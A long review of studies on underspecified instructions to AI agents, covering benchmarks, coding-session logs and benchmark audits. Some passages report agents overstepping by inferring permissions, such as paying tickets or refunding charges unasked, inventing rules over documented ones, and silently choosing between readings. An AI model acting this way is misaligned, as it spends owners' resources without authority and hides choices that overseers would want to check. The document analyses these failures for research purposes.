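Research tasks were harder than software tasks even with full instructions. When the message was partial, agents kept about 6% of their full-instruction success on research tasks, compared with 26% on software tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how violations become visible. A program that violates an unstated software requirement often prints the error when run on old records. An unstated research requirement might concern the range of values to test or which control to include. A study with the wrong control runs without an error message, so the agent can learn of the requirement only by reading.

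### Why feedback and planning fall short

After a failed submission, the simulated owner describes what went wrong in practice, such as a customer paying twice, without stating the rule that the submission broke. With this feedback, Kimi-K3's success rate on software tasks came within 7.5 points of its rate with the full message. Feedback therefore works fairly well for some models, but they receive it only after submitting faulty work.

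Agents often fixed the reported case without meeting the general requirement behind it. In one task, the owner reports that a program finished reading data without closing its network connection. The requirement is that the program closes the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. The complaint covers only the first case, so an agent can resolve it without meeting the full requirement. Across the eight large models, agents fixed 45% of the reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They fixed the remaining 40% in neither submission, although the same models met 84% of that group when the message stated the rule.

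Liu and colleagues also tried a *plan mode* on three models. The agent first investigates the project without being able to edit it, then writes a plan and carries it out. This raised no model's success rate:

| Model | Score: partial | Score: plan mode | Success: partial | Success: plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
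| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 21.9% |

Luna's small gain in score is probably noise, since three repeated runs of the ordinary partial condition averaged 44.7%. DeepSeek's drop is larger than the variation between its runs. Agents tended to stop investigating too early and then faithfully carry out a plan that covered only part of the task. This simple plan mode didn't do better, but one that made agents check each record before writing anything might.

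An audit of 100 failed attempts in the partial condition assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own instead of the one the project documents | 25 |
| A test run printed the violation, and the agent changed nothing | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it | 10 |
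| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five rows add up to 72 failures in which the agent mishandled the available evidence. The small models account for 18 of the 100 failures and 14 of the breakdowns. At least 68 of the other 82 failures involve mishandled evidence. This share is high partly because Liu and colleagues made sure that evidence for every requirement was available. In a real project, some of it would be missing. But the 21 cases in which the agent had the error on its screen are hard to blame on the owner's message.

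### What models do when a prompt is silent

TiGanEval's requirements are particular to one project. Others are so common that a model may meet them out of habit. Someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China probably wants to hear about visas, and a travel company could either write that into its prompt or trust the model to mention it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how safe it is to trust the model. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who made Orchid.)

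The researchers chose three jobs that a company might give a model: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. For each job, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model's list of possible failures and mistakes in actual outputs. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important. Each prompt stated a different 10 of the 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Scripts and a language model checked whether the outputs met each requirement, and the model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

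Across three models, leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which outputs met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The average rate at which models meet unstated requirements must be higher than 41.1%, because that figure excludes cases where a model usually meets the requirement, such as by mentioning visas in nine itineraries out of ten.

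The models did best on format, meeting 70.7% of unstated requirements at that level. Many users want a summary at the top, and Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to provide one. The models met only 22.9% of requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Avoiding the double charge in the shop is one such requirement, since it applies only after a timeout.

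A model's default behavior can also change when its developer releases a new version. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. With the same prompts, one update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as results for stated ones. When a requirement is unstated, a new version has no fixed wording to follow, so its behavior depends on what the latest training happened to encourage.

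The obvious remedy is to state everything, but the models followed long lists less well. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If the 19 were independent, the chance that an output met all of them would be

$$0.987^{19}\approx 78\%\qquad\text{at the first rate, and}\qquad 0.85^{19}\approx 5\%\qquad\text{at GPT-4o's.}$$

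Some requirements conflict. For example, making a product description easy to skim may break other rules about format. Other requirements went unmet without such a conflict, as when GPT-4o nearly stopped using analogies and examples because the request for them was one of many.

A search procedure that chose which requirements to state dropped about half of them, mostly ones the model met anyway, and raised Llama's average from 79.7% to 83.5%. The procedure needs a complete list of requirements and a way to check each one, so it only helps developers who already know all their requirements.

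These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. In TiGanEval, the eight large models met 84% to 94% of the requirements when the message stated all five. Five is far fewer than 19, but the tasks are much harder than describing a product. Stating every requirement seems to be good advice when the list is short. The 60 requirements may also make the problem look worse than it is, because a single annotator's vote could add a requirement that other users wouldn't care about.

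### Passing the tests and being good enough

Both of these experiments turn each requirement into a pass-or-fail check. Quality standards are harder to treat this way, and software offers an unusual chance to see what such checks miss. Most large projects have both automatic tests and *maintainers*, who read each proposed change (a *pull request*) and decide whether to accept it. A change can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard to read.

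METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to accept. Only four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, whereas the original tasks took about 80 minutes.

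METR had checked that the task descriptions were clear and that the public project contained everything needed to complete the tasks. Most of the missing standards were therefore ones an agent could find by reading the project's documentation or imitating its existing code. The inadequate tests may be an exception, because the agent's instructions discussed testing and so partly stated that requirement.

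A larger comparison avoids having METR's own staff as judges. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They would have accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score

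$$\frac{34}{68}=50\%.$$

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 points below their test scores.

Unstated quality standards explain only part of this gap. The maintainers' reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the reported problem. In the last case, the agent violated the stated request and the tests missed it. The agents also had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

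Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests in a pull request often check for one particular change rather than any acceptable solution, so an agent may fail for choosing a different but equally good design. METR looked for such cases in a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found one among 27 issues.

The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that what counts as acceptable depends partly on the reviewer, and an agent can't look up a standard that reviewers don't share. Some of the disagreement comes from the artificial setting, in which the maintainers judged old changes without their usual automatic checks. Still, they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disputes were over finishing touches.

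### Preferences revealed a little at a time

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can draw out preferences in conversation when no file records them. A simulated traveller asks for help with things such as flights, hotels and restaurants, without mentioning any preferences at first. If the agent asks about a relevant preference, the traveller hints at it. For example, someone who wants direct flights might say that they keep a packed schedule and like to spend as little time in transit as possible. If the conversation stalls, the traveller volunteers a preference.

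The agent then recommends one option for each part of the trip. An option that violates any of the traveller's preferences scores 0. The cheapest option that satisfies them all scores 1, and a more expensive one that does so scores 0.8. This is one of the few tests that score acceptable answers differently from ideal ones, but it does so only for price. Every other preference is a strict requirement.

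On average, the 11 models' recommendations satisfied all of the traveller's preferences about 20% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, at 36%. According to the published counts, four of the 19 options for each part of a trip are suitable, so a random choice would succeed $4/19\approx 21\%$ of the time. Only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did clearly better than chance.

The models asked about too few of the traveller's preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most, but its questions brought out only 26% of the total, and the traveller volunteered another 8%. Its overall score was slightly below GPT-4o's, so it didn't make full use of what it had learned. Longer conversations didn't reliably help any of the models, because the models tended to repeat themselves or wander off the subject.

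When agents could recommend several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although it uncovered fewer preferences (15% instead of 27%). Qian and colleagues rightly regard this as guessing, but a real traveller might be happy to look through a short list. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

The simulated traveller has a complete set of preferences from the start and reveals them slowly, whereas a person planning a holiday may form some preferences only after seeing the prices.

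### Inferring too much

An agent can also infer too much. If it acts on its own idea of what the user needs, it will sometimes do things the user never asked for and doesn't want. In the most common failure in Liu and colleagues' audit, which accounted for 25 of the 100 cases, the agent invented a rule, ignored the one in the project's documentation and stuck to its own through repeated submissions.

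The alternative is strict obedience, which lowered success in the literal condition. With an agent that inferred nothing, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate was 3.1% on the first submission and 14.1% after four, compared with 10.9% and 29.7% in the partial condition. All eight large models scored lower in the literal condition than in the partial condition at every stage. But TiGanEval can't fully resolve the objection, because it checks only five requirements. An agent that also reworded the shop's receipts would lose no points. METR's maintainers would be more likely to notice, since they read the whole change and could reject one that interfered with unrelated code.

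Agents can infer limits or permissions. An agent that infers a limit does the requested work more carefully, while one that infers a permission does extra work or uses powers that nobody clearly gave it. Charging each order once is a limit. If the same agent found last month's double charges in the logs and refunded them, it would be inferring permission to spend the shop's money, and it might be wrong even if every refund was due. She and colleagues' agent wrongly inferred a permission when it took "handle" to mean that it could pay overdue tickets.

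A mistaken limit can also do harm, since an agent that wrongly believes it needs the director's approval may leave the work unfinished. But unfinished work is usually easier to fix than a payment or a deletion, so it seems reasonable to require stronger evidence for a permission than for a limit.

The distinction doesn't settle every case. The correct module for the shop sometimes doesn't pay again, so an agent that builds it both adds a limit and overrules part of the owner's instruction. The agent should at least tell the owner. An owner who doesn't know whether the timed-out payments went through can't answer a question about that, but can easily decide what the module should do after the agent shows them the logs.

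OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, directs a model to follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories, such as those that call for a refusal. It doesn't require the model to interpret them literally. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version includes working to "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" among the spec's guidelines. The model therefore has to judge when a question is worth interrupting the user.

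Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Guidance given through training can benefit users who would never think to tell an agent that their instructions may be mistaken.

TiGanEval's literal and partial conditions differ only in the prompt, and a sentence telling agents to treat the owner's message as evidence raised the large models' first scores by 16 to 34 points. That sentence may also have made them more willing to overstep, but measuring that would require a test that deducts points for unwanted changes.

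## Evidence from real requests and working sessions

Measuring how often double meanings and gaps occur in real instructions requires records of people at work, because experiments that insert these problems can't show how common they are. Most of the available records come from software development. The researchers who categorized them were usually studying other questions, so their categories seldom match the distinction between linguistic ambiguity and task underspecification.

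### Pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a published collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 user messages. The sessions came from 589 developers working on about 700 projects. They had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs each session alongside the code it produced, and had agreed to make the logs public. Around 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and about 16% came from the project that develops Entire.

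A language model labelled user messages as *pushback* when the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A turn is one user message and the agent's response to it. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The pushback figure is less exact than it looks. On 100 test messages, the labelling model agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. If it mislabelled 21% of all messages, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%, depending on the direction of the mistakes. If it was equally likely to get either kind of message wrong, the true rate $p$ satisfies

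$$0.79\,p+0.21\,(1-p)=0.457,$$

which gives $p\approx 43\%$. Users certainly push back often, but the exact rate is uncertain.

Even perfectly accurate labels would not establish why users correct an agent or report a failure. The "correction" label covers users who supply missing context, clear up a misunderstanding, point out a factual error or change what they want. Among the examples in the labelling model's instructions, "Actually the API uses POST not GET" supplies a fact about how two programs communicate, and "On second thought, skip the tests" changes the request. Another example, "I said X not Y", could follow from an ambiguous instruction or from an agent ignoring a clear one. A failure report such as "it's still crashing" may only mean that the agent made a programming mistake.

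Individual sessions show that the causes vary. One user asked for an update to a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so they presumably saw nothing wrong with the wording. Another user had to point out a data field that the agent could have found for itself.

The topic of the work is weak evidence of why users push back. When Baumann and colleagues grouped messages by topic, pushback was highest, at 74%, for work on user interfaces and for debugging the records of a version-control system. The debugging group comes mostly from Entire's own project. The high rate for user interfaces would make sense if many complaints are about taste, since it is hard to describe how a page should look before seeing it. But users may also catch more mistakes in this work, because mistakes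 on a screen are easier to spot than mistakes in a database.

Users are also especially likely to interrupt an agent when it finishes planning. The command that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all the agent's tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the request and what it has assumed about the missing details, while both are still easy to change.

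### Nitpickers and vague requesters

Baumann and colleagues also had a model classify the user in each session. *Expert nitpickers* keep the same goal and make precise corrections, *vague requesters* give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and *mind changers* switch goals partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, accounting for 36.7% of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. The remaining 59% or so of vibe coding sessions involved vague requesters or users who fit no type, and vague requesters can't have exceeded 36.7% because nitpickers were the largest group.

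The share of vague requesters does not measure the share of underspecified instructions. Under the labelling instructions, the model chooses "vague requester" for anyone who mostly types short commands, confirmations or choices between options, so someone who writes a thorough first message and then answers "yes" ten times could get that label. Nitpickers may also write underspecified instructions, and may correct the agent so much because their first message left out constraints and preferences that they hold quite firmly. The labels are rough. Two people agreed on 79% of the sessions they both sorted, and the model matched the agreed human label 69% of the time.

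### What first messages leave out

Liu and colleagues, who built TiGanEval to test whether agents work out unstated requirements, looked more directly at what was missing. They randomly sampled 100 SWE-chat sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each, and had people read them in two stages.

First, the annotators marked an opening instruction as incomplete if important requirements about the task's scope, or about how to carry out, check or deliver the work, appeared only in later messages. This was true of 56% of the 100 sessions, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

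For the incomplete sessions, the annotators then examined the later messages that added or changed a requirement, leaving out replies such as "continue". They judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of these requirements before the user stated them.

Liu and colleagues describe the 52% as requirements that an agent could have inferred "from the project itself", but they counted any evidence that existed before the user's message, including errors and results from the agent's own work. Some of these requirements therefore could not have been inferred at the start. The annotators also knew what each requirement turned out to be, and most things look easier to infer in hindsight. So 52% is probably an upper estimate of what a good agent could have anticipated.

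The 56% figure, however, may underestimate task underspecification. When an agent guesses a missing detail correctly, the user has no reason to mention it, so the first instruction looks complete.

The coding scheme has no category for linguistic ambiguity. Suppose a user sends the company email about old accounts, the agent archives the reports, and the user replies that "them" meant the accounts. An annotator could count this reply as a new requirement, which would make the first instruction incomplete, or as a repetition of the old one, which would leave it out of the count. Neither choice would record that the agent had misread a pronoun. So Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that missing requirements are common, but it can't show that they are more common than linguistic ambiguity.

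*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) sorted a larger number of SWE-chat's opening messages by the information they contain. It started with the 1,589 that asked the agent to write new code or fix a bug, but more than half of these were not typed by users. Language models had written 542, mostly as plans from an earlier step in Claude Code, and other tools had inserted or wrapped another 273. Removing these and 56 others left 718 messages.

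Liu and colleagues don't mention a similar filter. Plans written by agents tend to be detailed, so if their 100 sessions contained many such plans, more than 56% of the instructions that people typed could have been incomplete.

Of the 718 messages, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem and incidental details such as a link or a date. The table compares the messages with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, another collection of repairs to real software projects.

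| Information | Users' first messages | Test descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug reports: steps that reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug reports: the computer and software in use | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |

An agent can sometimes infer information that a user leaves out. If a user writes that a program crashes when the input is empty, the implied request is to stop the crash. Kim and colleagues therefore tested how much the missing information mattered. They took 381 tasks from the two collections, removed information until the mix of details matched what users provide, and rewrote the descriptions in a casual style. They then gave the original and rewritten versions to seven models. On average, the models solved 46.8% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 40.4% with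 the realistic ones.

This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to measuring the overall loss, because the omissions occur about as often as they do in SWE-chat. The drop of 6.4 points is much smaller than the drops in experiments that deliberately removed what agents couldn't guess. Bug fixes lost about 9 points and feature requests about 4. In tests with four of the models, describing the expected behavior added about 8 points on bug fixes, and giving a reason for wanting the feature added up to 7 points on feature requests. Reproduction steps and details of the software in use made no measurable difference, presumably because the agent could run the program to find them out.

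The real loss may be larger than 6.4 points. As discussed below, models have memorised some of these tasks, which would help them fill in the missing information. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of requirements that the original descriptions left out.

Kim and colleagues also classified each message's style by whether it was formal, imperative, confident or in the first person. Changing the style had small effects that differed between models. None of these properties measures ambiguity, since a message in any style can have one meaning or several.

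*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a milder problem among a different set of users. It covers 13,530 sessions that changed code, all from a commercial coding assistant in everyday use. In 53% of them, the user opened with a clear symptom and no theory about its cause, so at most 47% opened vaguely. The paper's example of a clear opening is "Exported dates are one day early", and its vague version is "The export looks off". This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because the clear opening would also count as a bare problem statement. The vague opening also has a single reading but lacks information about what is wrong, so this coding scheme, too, sorts messages by how much they specify.

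### Requests written for tools

The source that comes closest to counting both problems is Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*. They picked 100 online services that a program can call, for purposes ranging from sport to finance, and asked ten volunteers to write an instruction for each. Then they went through the resulting 1,000 requests by hand and sorted the faulty ones:

| Fault | Share of faulty requests | Example or meaning |
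|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | An alarm request with no time |
| Errors | 17.3% | A wrong password |
| Beyond the tools | 15.3% | No available service can do it |
| Multiple references | 11.3% | The director of "The Matrix", which has several versions |

The shares are consistent with a total of 150 faulty requests, split into 84, 26, 23 and 17. Missing information was about five times as common as multiple references.

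The first category is task underspecification and the last is close to referential ambiguity, so the list allows a rough direct comparison of the two. But it has no category for words with several senses, unclear grouping or unclear scope. Wang and colleagues also note that multiple references are harder to detect than missing information. Anyone who checks what the service requires will notice a missing alarm time, but a reader has to know that a second version of a film exists to notice the ambiguity. The 11.3% could therefore be too low.

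A bigger problem is that volunteers wrote the requests to order and didn't need the results, although Wang and colleagues describe them as real-world instructions. Someone who wants to know who directed a film has a particular film in mind and may add the year if there is a risk of confusion. A volunteer inventing that request may not have a particular film in mind, so there may be no intended reading for an agent to find. Volunteers may also omit details, such as the time for an alarm, that someone who needed to wake up at six would never forget. Both effects inflate the number of faults, and it isn't clear which type they inflate more.

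These requests also each involve a single call to a single service. An agent on a long task might fill in many of the missing details by looking things up, but it also comes across more files, people and accounts that a description could refer to.

### Why agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses far more data than any of these. It draws on 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the sessions themselves, so they had Claude work out the reasons and group them. These are the most common ones:

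| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give corrections or technical details that Claude lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
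| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change requirements | 5% |

Most of the reasons on the left concern something the user hadn't provided or decided. The largest group is choices between approaches, which suggests that agents often find several ways to satisfy a request and can't tell which one the user would prefer. But a question about whether "accounts" means logins or customers could go under "a choice between approaches" or "a vague or incomplete request", and neither label would show that the question was about a word's meaning.

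The reasons on the right are some evidence that the later requirements in Liu and colleagues' figures aren't mostly changes of mind. Users interrupted to supply context or corrections about six times as often as they did to change requirements. The comparison is loose, because an interruption isn't the same as an ordinary follow-up message and "corrections" includes fixes to the agent's plain mistakes.

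Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked. The two studies cover different users and may define a request for clarification differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate their category for such requests with the agent's built-in tool for asking questions. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions the agent wrote as ordinary text.

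A list of reasons for stopping can only include problems that the agent noticed. An agent that takes "accounts" to mean logins without considering the alternative won't stop to ask, so its mistake can't appear in the left half of the table. If the user catches the mistake, it might appear in the right half, but it would be listed as a "correction".

### Reports that people write for each other

People also leave things out when they write to other people. On GitHub, users of open-source software report problems, called *issues*, to its maintainers. SWE-bench, a collection of tasks for coding agents, pairs past issues with tests from their eventual fixes. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers rated 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench issues. Three developers rated each issue from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that it was too underspecified to be a fair test.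 OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified.

Keeping the most severe rating was a cautious way to build a test, but it makes issues look worse than a typical reader would find them. If each developer had flagged issues independently with probability $q$, then

$$1-(1-q)^3=0.383,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx 15\%.$$

The average developer thought that between about 13% and 38.3% of the issues were too unclear to work from. The share would be about 13% if only one developer had objected to each flagged issue, and 38.3% if the developers had agreed perfectly.

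The rating scale also combines missing details with ambiguity, so the 38.3% can't be divided between the two. OpenAI told the developers to rate an issue 1 if it had "some blanks to fill in" but still a sensible interpretation, and 2 if it was vague and "there is room for ambiguity".

In one issue from the collection, a user reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to display a particular warning that the setting will be removed. The maintainers chose the wording of that warning while discussing the fix, after the user had filed the report, so the user couldn't have stated this requirement. A human developer could take part in such a discussion, but an agent in this test got only the original report.

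OpenAI used the ratings to select 500 issues without serious problems, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines the 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that accepted only one of several correct programs. In 26 of the 138 (18.8%), the tests checked for something that the description never mentioned.

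Three developers had reviewed each of those 26 tasks for missing information and passed them all, so a description can leave out a whole requirement and still seem complete. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three faults. The person who reported the fault clearly asked for one repair, and the makers of the test took the other two from reports by different people. The count is therefore better evidence about faulty tests than about how people write.

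The same review found that every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't specify, and linked it to the software's release notes.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has similar faults. A later audit by OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The four main types of fault include prompts that omit requirements an agent couldn't reasonably infer and prompts that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The audit has no separate type for prompts with two readings.

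### Counting both problems in the same records

The table shows where each source would put the two problems.

| Source | Material | Missing details | Double meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 volunteered coding sessions | Part of "correction" | Part of "correction" |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 of those sessions | Incomplete first instruction | No category |
| Kim and colleagues | 718 first messages from those sessions | Absent types of information | No category |
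| Wu and colleagues | 13,530 sessions with a commercial assistant | Vague symptom | No category |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 requests written to order | Missing key information | Multiple references only |
| Anthropic | A million turns and interruptions | Several categories | No category |
| OpenAI | 1,699 GitHub issues | "Underspecified" | "Underspecified" |

Only Wang and colleagues and HiL-Bench count linguistic ambiguity and task underspecification separately. Wang and colleagues include just one type of linguistic ambiguity, and nobody needed answers to the requests they studied. HiL-Bench's counts cover obstacles that its annotators planted. None of these sources gives the relative frequency of the two problems in real work.

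The sessions are also a biased sample. SWE-chat leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, because Entire publishes a log only when the user saves some code. The included sessions have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this would fall to 51 if the missing sessions made up 30% of the total and deserved a rating of zero. A serious misunderstanding at the start is a good reason to give up on a session, so the worst cases of both problems may be missing.

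Nearly all the evidence is also about software. Programmers share technical vocabulary, which probably makes double meanings rarer, and they have code and tests that can reveal a missing requirement. In an office, "accounts" has more possible meanings, and no error message appears when a report has the wrong format. It is hard to predict whether ambiguity or underspecification would be more common there.

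Half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat took about 20 seconds or less, and 90% took less than a minute and a half. These users were mostly present and could correct the agent quickly, unlike someone who hands over a long task and comes back hours later.

SWE-chat's transcripts are public, so researchers could use them to count both problems. For each correction, they would first ask whether the original instruction, as the user meant it, already required what the user is now asking for. If it didn't, the user has either filled a gap or changed their mind. If it did, they would ask whether a careful reader could have understood the original words differently. If so, the cause is probably linguistic ambiguity, and if not, the agent made a mistake. The repeated request about the README file would count as a response to an agent mistake, and the explanation that the API uses POST would count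 as a filled gap or a change of mind.

This method would still miss ambiguous sentences that never led to a correction. In many of these, the agent chose the intended reading, and leaving them out does no harm if the aim is to measure the problems ambiguity causes. In others, the agent chose the wrong reading and the user never found out. That could be common, since the agents that Stoisser and colleagues tested almost never told the user that they had chosen between two columns. Finding these cases would require listing the possible readings of each first message before looking at what the agent did, then checking which one it followed.
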